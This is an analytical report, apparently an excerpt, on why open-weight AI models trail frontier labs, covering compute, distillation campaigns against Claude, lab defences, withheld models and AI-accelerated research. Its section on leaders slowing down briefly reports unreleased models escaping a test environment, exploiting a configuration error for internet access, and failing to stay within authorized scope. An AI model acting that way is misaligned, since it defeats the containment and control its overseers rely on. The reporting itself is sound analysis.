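The difference may be smaller for individual models. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used 4 × 10^24 FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train R1, and guesses that OpenAI used about ten times as much for o1, which R1 rivalled. Open models' training compute has fallen further behind the frontier over time, though not dramatically. These comparisons are rough, partly because the models trained with the most compute are not always the best. Epoch AI suspects, for example, that xAI used its compute inefficiently for Grok 3 and Grok 4.

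American export controls are the main reason to expect *k* to rise for Chinese publishers. On 16 November 2026 the US government said it would further restrict China's access to advanced chips from companies such as Nvidia, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Chinese companies can offset some of the shortage with smuggled chips, rented cloud computing and chips made in China, but Chinese chipmakers are behind and cannot increase production quickly. Epoch AI therefore thinks the capability gap between American and Chinese AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years. It is less sure about the longer run, when Chinese chips may have caught up.

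The controls don't apply to American publishers such as Meta and Amazon, which can buy as many chips as they can afford. Tighter controls would therefore leave their open models about where they are now, behind the best Chinese ones.

### Inventing methods and borrowing them

A discovery that saves everyone the same share of compute leaves the leader's advantage intact. Epoch AI therefore asks whether each way of catching up helps the poorer company more than the richer one.

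A follower could invent better methods of its own. DeepSeek has done this several times, for example with MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs for long texts, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. Scarce compute gives a company a reason to look for such savings. It also makes risky ideas easier to try, because a failure wastes a smaller training run.

But testing ideas also takes compute, and the biggest ideas seem to take the most. A University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and ran some small tests for Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*. It found that researchers had needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the most important advances, and could not simply have scaled them up from small versions. The leading labs can also pay more for talent. Junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI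 and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and they still earn about twice as much after adjusting for purchasing power.

Google and OpenAI produced the modern language model, the scaling laws that guide its training, and the first reasoning models. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that better-resourced labs are, if anything, more likely to make such discoveries. It concedes that the discoveries may not have required much compute at the time, which weakens the evidence. Still, none of this suggests that followers innovate so much faster than leaders that they could make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute.

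Followers can also work out the leaders' methods. AlphaFold 2 is DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew its design only in outline, yet built a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80% on a standard measure of accuracy, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2, and used roughly half the compute. Similarly, several labs had their own reasoning models within months of o1, and Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic needed only about two weeks.

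Methods flow in both directions, though. Leading labs can copy open publishers more easily than open publishers can copy them, because open publishers describe their work in detail. Researchers also move both ways between poorer and richer institutions. Zhipu and MiniMax use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which would make little sense if they could copy working recipes. Copying probably does more to keep *m* from falling below 1, by leaving the leaders with fewer secrets, than to push it far above 1.

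### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is more one-sided, because a weaker model can learn more from a stronger one than the reverse. A developer starts with its own model, the student, which has already learned from a large body of text. The developer collects problems in the skill it wants to teach, such as mathematics or programming, and has the stronger model, the teacher, answer them. It discards bad answers, for instance by checking a solution against the known result or running a program to see if it works. It then trains the student to predict the remaining answers token by token, as the student earlier learned to predict ordinary text. This gives the student worked solutions that it would otherwise have had to find by long trial and error.

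Distillation, in its original and stricter sense, trains a student model on the probabilities that a teacher model gives to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information than the finished text, but a closed model's customers usually see only the text.

A small amount of training data can have a large effect. Mediafax's *China își antrenează modelele AI cu răspunsurile ChatGPT*, a Romanian summary of a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 study at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated and reworked them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to train a 72-billion-weight Qwen model from Alibaba.

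The best public evidence on how much a student model can learn comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach several Qwen models with 800,000 examples of about 5,000 tokens each, or four billion in all. The table shows the results on AIME (competition mathematics), MATH (broader and easier mathematics problems) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each prediction.

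| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Qwen student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The largest student kept about 90% of the teacher's score on the two harder tests. The smallest scored fairly well on MATH but not far above chance on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad range of abilities.

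How much compute distillation saves depends heavily on the test. An undistilled model would need several times as much pre-training compute to match the students on GPQA, but hundreds of times as much or more to match them on MATH. Savings across a wide range of skills are harder to measure. Ai2's Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its recipe, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound on distillation's saving in that case. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini probably has several times fewer weights than GPT-5, yet people comparing their answers preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time. The smaller model does noticeably worse when a task requires a lot of knowledge. Epoch AI bases its guess of a several-fold saving, which the earlier value of *m* = 3 reflects, on limited evidence like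 this.

Distillation cannot replace reinforcement learning. A student model trained only on a teacher's successful solutions gets little practice recovering from its own mistakes, and it will make many on a long task. Lambert argues that good reasoning across many kinds of task usually requires large-scale trial and error. Followers must therefore still build training environments and pay for the compute to use them. Interconnects says distillation contributes only "a bit" to open models' quality.

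### What Anthropic accused its competitors of

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of secretly collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, in breach of Anthropic's terms of service and its ban on commercial use in China. The companies focused on programming, tool use and agentic tasks, which Claude did best. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers, which could support reinforcement learning as well as imitation. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

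Later accusations were larger. According to Lawfare, Anthropic told American lawmakers that operators connected to Alibaba had generated 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks of spring 2026. By September, ThePrint reports, Anthropic had named seven Chinese labs and attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone. The table converts these counts into tokens, using Lambert's suggested figure of about 10,000 tokens per exchange.

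| Company | When Claude answered | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Tokens (rough) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Before late February 2026 | Over 150,000 | 1.5 billion |
| Moonshot | Before late February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | 34 billion |
| MiniMax | Before late February 2026 | Over 13 million | 130 billion |
| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | 28.8 million | 290 billion |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 (overlaps with the row above) | Over 151 million | 1.5 trillion |

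Lambert thinks a data set the size of MiniMax's could meaningfully improve a model. DeepSeek's, at 1.5 billion tokens, would be less than half the size of the one it used to teach the Qwen students, so this campaign alone cannot explain much of the company's progress. DeepSeek may have had other sources, since three American agencies trace its activity back to at least late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Still, the amount of copying does not match the quality of the results very well. MiniMax collected nearly four times as much as Moonshot, but Moonshot had one of the two best open models by the summer.

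Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from technical records, which it has not published. It also has an interest in the conclusion, because it supports export controls. It argues that the progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on American models, so people are wrong to take that progress as proof that the controls have failed. It also argues that distillation strengthens the case for controls, since large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips.

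Lichtenberg (2026), reporting for Fortune, described the February accusation as part of a long dispute over where standard industry practice becomes fraud. Distillation is legal in itself, and American labs routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The objection is to collecting a competitor's answers in violation of its terms. Moonshot has denied developing its models this way. Alibaba did not respond to the Chinese newspaper Global Times. In the newspaper's article *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Chen and Zhang (2026) quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian called the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and described distillation as a common way of making models smaller.

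Chinese industry sources told Reuters that better algorithms and model designs had also contributed to their progress, while Washington attributed much of it to copying. Neither side has given a figure. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that Anthropic's figures describe campaigns against Claude and do not measure how much distillation matters to Chinese AI as a whole. Word patterns hint that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on those of Google's Gemini, but Epoch AI doesn't know how much weight to give this evidence, and has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

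### Attempts to stop it

In a memo to a congressional committee on 12 February 2026, OpenAI had already accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American labs, and Google reported stopping a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against Gemini, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. The White House promised in April to act against such copying. In July, American officials raised it with Chinese regulators in Chengdu, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions against companies whose copying amounted to theft. The Chinese side called distillation a standard technique and said it was open to acting against proven theft, but made no firm commitment.

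The National Security Agency, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA followed on 8 September with a public advisory that named six Chinese companies. Ten days later, *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) reported that China had warned of countermeasures if America tried to constrain its models. A Chinese government programme published in January supports distillation for industrial uses, but does not ask companies to use American models.

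The labs' own defences may matter more. OpenAI said in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September, that it had stopped an effort to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal working that customers do not normally see. It linked a core group of the accounts involved to people at Moonshot, according to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities*.

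Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) announced that new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company had also banned tens of thousands of accounts. It said Z.ai had tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3, and Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

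That percentage comes from Anthropic's own evaluation, and the company does not know how long the safeguards will hold. Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* reports that because of them, Anthropic gave up several trillion tokens of paid traffic, some developers had to change their software, and customers now pay for certain blocked requests even when they did nothing wrong. Anthropic puts wrongly blocked requests at under 0.1%. A lab short of revenue might not keep such safeguards for long.

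When one lab tightens its defences, copiers can also switch to another lab's model. In late October The Information reported, citing unnamed sources, that DeepSeek and Moonshot had turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its protections, and had relied heavily on it for their latest models, including Kimi K3.1 Pro. IBTimes UK stresses that no public technical records confirm this. If the report is true, blocking distillation requires every lab that sells access to a frontier model to defend it about equally well.

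### How quickly a known capability becomes cheap

The compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls every year, whether or not anyone copies. Researchers call this catch-up algorithmic progress when a model has already reached that level. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten.

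The highest recent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. The paper compared the Artificial Analysis index scores of models from 2023 to 2025 with Epoch AI's estimates of their training compute. For each level of capability, it fitted a line through the models that had reached that level with less compute than any earlier one, to measure how fast the compute needed was falling. The median across levels was a sixteenfold fall per year, and an average that gave more weight to the levels the researcher trusted most was about sixtyfold. An older study by Ho and colleagues (2024), which covered 2012 to 2023 and only the first stage of training, found a threefold fall per year.

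MIRI's own forecast for the following year was about twentyfold, with an 80% interval from twofold to 200-fold. One commenter on the full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought figures of 16 to 26 were reasonable for the cost of reaching a benchmark score. But the commenter thought they overstated real progress, because newer models are more closely tuned to benchmarks and more likely to have seen the questions.

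These rates give a second way to estimate the lag. Suppose the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor *A* each year, and the follower's own compute grows by a factor *c*. After *t* years the follower needs 1/*A*^*t* of what the leader originally used and has *c*^*t*/*k* of it. It catches up when the two are equal:

lag in years = ln(*k*) / ln(*A* × *c*)

The table uses *k* = 10. Its last column assumes that the follower's compute triples every year.

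| Yearly fall in compute needed | Lag if the follower's compute stays fixed | Lag if it triples every year |
|---|---|---|
| 3× (Ho and colleagues) | 25 months | 13 months |
| 16× (MIRI, median) | 10 months | 7 months |
| 20× (MIRI, forecast) | 9 months | 7 months |
| 60× (MIRI, weighted average) | 7 months | 5 months |

MIRI's rates imply a lag of five to ten months, in line with most of the measured lags. The older rate implies more than a year, which is longer than the lags measured for recent models. The calculation leaves out *m* because the observed fall in compute already includes whatever followers gained by copying. Epoch AI suspects that most of the progress comes from better training data, and a stronger model's answers are one source of such data. MIRI's figures therefore cannot show how quickly the compute needed for a given capability would fall if distillation stopped.

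### What the evidence supports

This table uses the earlier formula to work backward from the measured lag to *m*, with the leader's effective compute growing fifteenfold a year.

| Measured lag | *m* if *k* = 10 | *m* if *k* = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months (ECI, generous rule) | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| 6 months (ECI, strict rule) | 2.6 | 5.2 |
| 9 months (private benchmarks) | 1.3 | 2.6 |

An *m* of 8 would require copying to help more than any direct evidence suggests. The most plausible combination is a *k* of 10 to 20 and an *m* of 2 to 5. Distillation accounts for only part of that *m*, which covers everything that makes followers efficient, including their own inventions. Copying therefore makes up for a good part of the missing compute, but far from all of it.

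If distillation multiplies the follower's efficiency by *d*, blocking it completely would lengthen the lag by ln(*d*)/ln(15) years, whatever the value of *k*. A *d* of 2 would add three months, a *d* of 3 would add five, and the sixfold upper bound from Olmo 3 would add only eight. With a *d* of 3, open models that are now six months behind would be 11 months behind, just within Cottier's one-year standard. On private benchmarks, their lag would grow from nine months to 14, which exceeds the standard.

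Complete blocking is unlikely. Even a 99% cut to the 1.5 trillion tokens in the largest campaign would still leave 15 billion, nearly four times as many as DeepSeek used to teach the Qwen students. Long agent tasks may need far more data than mathematics problems do, in which case the cut would have a larger effect.

The lag would also lengthen only once. Chip controls are a more lasting threat to Chinese open publishers because they could keep raising *k*. Tripling *k* adds the same five months to the lag as losing a threefold gain from distillation, but *k* could triple again.

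The effect of the new defences will take time to appear. A lag can grow by at most one day per day, so even if every lab had blocked all distillation on 12 October 2026, a five-month increase would not show in full before mid-March 2027. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published it in November, but Moonshot could have gathered much of its training data before the defences were in place.

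## Withheld models and AI that speeds up AI research

The measured lags of four to ten months mostly compare open-weight models with closed models that customers can already use. The companies that build closed models have them earlier, often by months, and use them in their own research. If a lab uses a model for four months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it six months after the release, then open models are ten months behind the internal frontier. More generally:

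lag behind the internal frontier = public lag + time the leader held its model − time the open publisher held its own

Open publishers seem to withhold their models only briefly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* cites evidence that Chinese labs tend to release their models quickly, while Anthropic and OpenAI often withhold their most capable ones for months. It therefore adds two months to the public lag of about seven months, a figure it takes from Epoch AI's work on Chinese models.

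### How long laboratories keep their models

Among withheld models, Anthropic's Mythos has the clearest dates. Dario Amodei wrote on X in October 2026 that Anthropic had held it back from February to June, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. Selected users got a version called Claude Mythos Preview in April.

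OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to customers in September but kept its full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. In August, OpenAI had warned that the model might be close to the level of cyber risk it calls "critical" (Gonzales, *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*, 2026). In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by a different, unreleased model. The Next Web linked that model to OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations.

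In November the testing organization METR described three more unreleased Anthropic models by codename. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months when Anthropic finished training them.

| Model | Inside the lab by | Released | Time held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos | February 2026 | April to selected users, June more widely | About 2 months, then 4 |
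| GPT-6 Astra | Early August 2026, still in training | September, with restricted hacking abilities | About a month or more |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | September 2026 | Not by 6 October | Unknown |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | July 2026 | Not by 5 November | 3 to 4 months so far |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | August or September 2026 | Not by 5 November | 1 to 3 months so far |
| Anthropic's Model 4 | September or October 2026 | Not by 5 November | Up to 2 months so far |

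Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and one of the three codenames may refer to them. If so, the longest of these delays is still about four months, shorter than the 218 days between the end of GPT-4's training and its release.

METR has also compared public and internal models by the length of the tasks they can complete, and Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports its estimates for mid-February to mid-March 2026. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 12 hours, and the companies' internal models probably managed 16 hours or more. At an 80% success rate, the task lengths were about 1.5 hours for public models and three to four hours for internal ones. At Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months, the internal models were ahead by at least two months at the 50% success rate and about six to eight months at the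 80% rate. These estimates are rough, since the interval around the 12-hour figure runs from 5 to 61 hours, and METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

If the internal frontier is 2 to 4 months ahead of the public one, Epoch AI's stricter estimate of a 6-month lag for open models becomes 8 to 10 months, which is still within Cottier's one-year standard. On private benchmarks, where open models are already 8 to 10 months behind, the lag would be 10 to 14 months. Whether open developers are keeping up may therefore depend on whether the standard refers to the public or the internal frontier.

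### Nothing to copy

A lab that sells access to a model can hide the model's reasoning, but customers still see much of what it does. When a programmer uses Claude through the API, for example, Claude edits files and runs tests on the programmer's own machine, where each step is visible. ChinaTalk points out that a copier can train on these steps and the finished code. A model that stays inside the lab gives copiers nothing to train on, and competitors may not even learn that its methods work.

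According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that the top American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs. IFP estimated that this alone should give them a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts the lead by about 6.5 months. These figures fit the earlier formula well. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of compute is worth a little over three months, and recovering half the lead corresponds to an *m* of 4. ChinaTalk suspects the full benefit of following is larger, because followers can also buy training environments and data sets much more cheaply a few months after the leaders do.

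Suppose the leading labs held every model for another six months. Starting from ChinaTalk's figures of seven months for the public lag and nine for the internal one, the result would depend on how much followers need released models:

| How much followers depend on released models | Public lag | Lag behind the internal frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Before the extra delay | 7 months | 9 months |
| Not at all | 1 month | 9 months |
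| Entirely | 7 months | 15 months |

The truth is probably between the last two rows. ChinaTalk expects such delays to preserve, and perhaps widen, the real American lead. Meanwhile, open models could appear to catch up only because the leaders had stopped releasing their best work. While closed labs are holding models for longer, a falling public lag is therefore weak evidence of better open models.

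### How much AI speeds up the leaders

A withheld model can also help build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation.

In September, Anthropic announced that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February, as Campbell reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (2026). These figures come from Anthropic's own index, with ratings made by its own models. The index measures Claude's share of the work, not how much faster the research goes. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and had no effect on the rest, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

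In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version of the same report was less definite, with a central estimate just below two and a note that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR read the private version and calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

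The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, including the scores of unreleased models. They found that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

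Unreleased models noticeably change the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher than the speed-up of 1.7 Anthropic had given in its technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer models still inside the company. According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, one could still argue from public models alone that Mythos was a single jump and the rate had otherwise stayed the same.

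There are good reasons to doubt that Anthropic's rate of improvement has doubled. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the speed-up fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, and that other reasonable choices of method gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR suggests that the index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. The index is also skewed towards tasks that are easy to check, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic employees estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treats those answers as very weak evidence.

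Outsiders can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He evidently thinks Anthropic has methods that its followers lack. This somewhat supports the secrecy advantage Aschenbrenner predicted, though it comes from a company that had recently filed to sell shares.

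A doubling in speed does not mean AI progress has become self-sustaining. Cunningham and others concluded in September that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough for that. METR found that people still direct the work at Anthropic and use AI mainly as an assistant. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that judgement.

### What the speed-up would do to the lag

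If the leader progresses *a* times as fast as a follower, the follower takes 12 months to cover what the leader covered in 12/*a* months. The lag therefore grows by 12 × (1 − 1/*a*) months each year.

| Leader's speed relative to the follower | Source of the figure | Yearly growth of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | Low figure that would not surprise METR | 2.8 months |
| 1.4 times | METR, all developers' models included | 3.4 months |
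| 1.9 times | METR, Anthropic's models | 5.7 months |
| 3 times | High figure that would not surprise METR | 8 months |

METR's central estimate thus matches the faster of the two accelerations considered earlier, in which the leader makes two years of progress in one. At that rate, a six-month lag would grow to more than a year in about twelve months.

The public figures don't show this. If Anthropic doubled its speed in October 2025 and open developers carried on as before, the lag should have started to grow around April 2026, when open developers, six months behind, reached the level Anthropic was at when it sped up. By early November the lag would have been about three and a half months longer. But by Raschka's figures, the lag at release fell by about a month between Kimi K3 in July and Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

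This may be partly because much of the acceleration is in models Anthropic has not released, which would make the public lag misleading. The speed-up could also be closer to 1.4, in which case the lag would be expected to grow by only two months by November, which is easy to miss among a handful of releases. Or the followers may have sped up too.

### The same help, a few months later

Open developers can use AI in their own research. A developer with a model as good as the leader's was six months ago might progress as fast as the leader did then. If so, it would stay six months behind however much the leader accelerated, but the gap in ability would widen as progress sped up. With the frontier rising by 14 ECI points a year, a six-month lag is a gap of 7 points. If that rate doubled, the gap would be 14 points.

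Followers can also use closed models. ChinaTalk describes a large grey market in China that resells access to Claude through foreign proxies, so some researchers there can probably use models that American customers have only just received. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that public models were rapidly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that those skills were becoming harder to measure.

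A follower probably gains less from the same model, though. Research agents and the experiments they propose both need chips, so a lab with a sixteenth of the leader's compute can run about a sixteenth as many of each. Open models also do worse on long tasks, which make up much of research. GLM-5.2, for example, stalled on AISI's simulated network. A few months' delay may also matter more than it used to. Anthropic's employees reported about twice the productivity gain from the newest internal model that they had reported from Mythos 5 a few months earlier, though their estimates may not be reliable.

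Followers will most likely get part of the speed-up. If AI doubled the leader's speed and made the follower 1.5 times as fast, the leader would be 1.33 times as fast as the follower and the lag would grow by three months a year. At that rate, open models would fall more than a year behind, past Cottier's limit, within a few years, but whether they would do so would still be in doubt at the end of 2027.

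### When the leaders slow down

In 2026 the two leading companies also deliberately held themselves back. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its test environment. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that training of Astra had stopped for more than two weeks and that the company's largest training run was still on hold, according to 杨's article on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI持续暂停前沿模型训练*.

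OpenAI paused training again in September, when a research model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company then used teams of agents to search for ways out of its restricted environments, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the pause lasted 11 days. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

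On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next frontier model from November to January. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training. The delay of at least six weeks was meant to improve security and alignment, and does not affect models already on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). Anthropic also postponed some product launches (IANS, 2026, *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*).

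Shelving a finished model shortens the public lag but not necessarily the internal one, because the company may still use the model itself. Pausing training can shorten both, though with a delay. Suppose open developers are six months behind and every leading lab stops training for two months. For the first six months after the pause begins, the open developers are still reaching levels of ability that the leaders reached before it, so the lag stays at six months. It drops to four months once they pass the level where the leaders paused. The gap in ability starts to narrow as soon as the pause begins.

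That example assumes that open developers keep their own pace. If they depend on copying, they will have less to copy as they approach leaders that have stopped, and will slow down too. By ChinaTalk's figures, Chinese labs are about seven months behind with the leaders' help and would be 13 or 14 months behind without it. If the American labs stopped, Chinese labs would therefore need between seven and 14 months to catch up. If the American labs instead gave up half their compute, they would lose only about three months of their lead, because each step in capability takes a multiple of the compute needed for the previous one.

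The pauses so far are probably too short to show up clearly in the lag. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days. The August one was longer, but OpenAI still released Astra in September. The lag is measured against whichever closed model leads, so a pause at one company matters only if no competitor takes its place. Anthropic's six-week pause is a larger share of the few months that usually separate the leading American companies than of the American lead over China. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei puts that lead at six to 12 months. Anthropic is using the time to move its most sensitive work to restricted computing clusters, which should make its weights and methods harder to steal.

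Outsiders cannot easily confirm such delays. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, but believes there was a delay because the company had already mentioned one of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators, outside researchers whom Anthropic and OpenAI have promised employee-like access, could eventually check these claims. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they have so far received less than that, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

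Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this absurdly short. Even over six more generations of Claude, the number he supposes, the waits would total only 12 weeks. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI*. That could have a much larger effect. Anthropic finished its three codenamed models only about one or two months apart, and a lab working at that speed might train a model's successor before it could legally use the model for capabilities research.

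Even advocates of slowing down do not intend to let followers catch up. Amodei wrote that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over authoritarian states, and he wants to keep that lead as large as possible. For *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Several told her that stricter chip controls and measures against distillation should come first. If governments and companies combine a slowdown with these restrictions, the leading open publishers, most of which are Chinese, will slow down too, and the lag may not shrink.

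## What open publishers have done so far

Several open publishers have delayed or weakened a model because they thought it might be dangerous, but there is no clear case of one permanently refusing to publish a near-frontier model mainly for that reason. Publishers that withheld their best weights were usually selling access to the model, so their conduct so far is little evidence for the second route.

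### Early caution at OpenAI and EleutherAI

In February 2019, OpenAI published only a small version of GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was one of the strongest language models of its day, so this was a case of the second route, although OpenAI withheld the full model for only nine months.

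OpenAI published no more language models until 2025. PYMNTS's *Meta Adds 'Multimodal' Models to Its Llama AI Stable* traces OpenAI's decision to close its models to a $1 billion investment from Microsoft. Microsoft made that investment in July 2019, while OpenAI was still releasing GPT-2 in stages. OpenAI had both safety and financial reasons to close its models, and outsiders cannot tell which mattered more.

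EleutherAI set out to build an open equivalent of GPT-3 and stopped at 20 billion parameters in 2022. One member said it stopped partly because a larger model might speed up the whole field. This concern about the pace of AI differs from Cottier's second route, which is about what people might do with the weights. EleutherAI also depended on borrowed hardware and never had a near-frontier model to withhold.

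### Meta closes its models and opens them again

Meta published its strongest models from Llama 2 in 2023 to Llama 4 in April 2025. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended this in a July 2024 letter. According to Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*, he expected AI to stay so competitive that publishing one model would not give away "a massive advantage". He also thought openness was safer, because governments and institutions with a lot of compute could keep bad actors with less compute in check. He added that selling access to models was not Meta's business.

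Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 was more guarded. He wrote that he wanted to share the benefits of superintelligence "as broadly as possible", but he warned of new safety concerns and said Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source (Bellan, 2025, *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*). By then Meta had previewed Llama 4 Behemoth, its most powerful model yet, but had not published it. Press reports blamed disappointing performance.

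In April 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing the weights. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model*, independent tests showed it closing the gap to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta therefore stopped publishing weights just when it had a model that customers might pay for. The Decoder thought Meta's enormous spending had to start paying for itself. Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company had "plans to open-source future versions", which suggests that danger was not the main reason for keeping this one closed.

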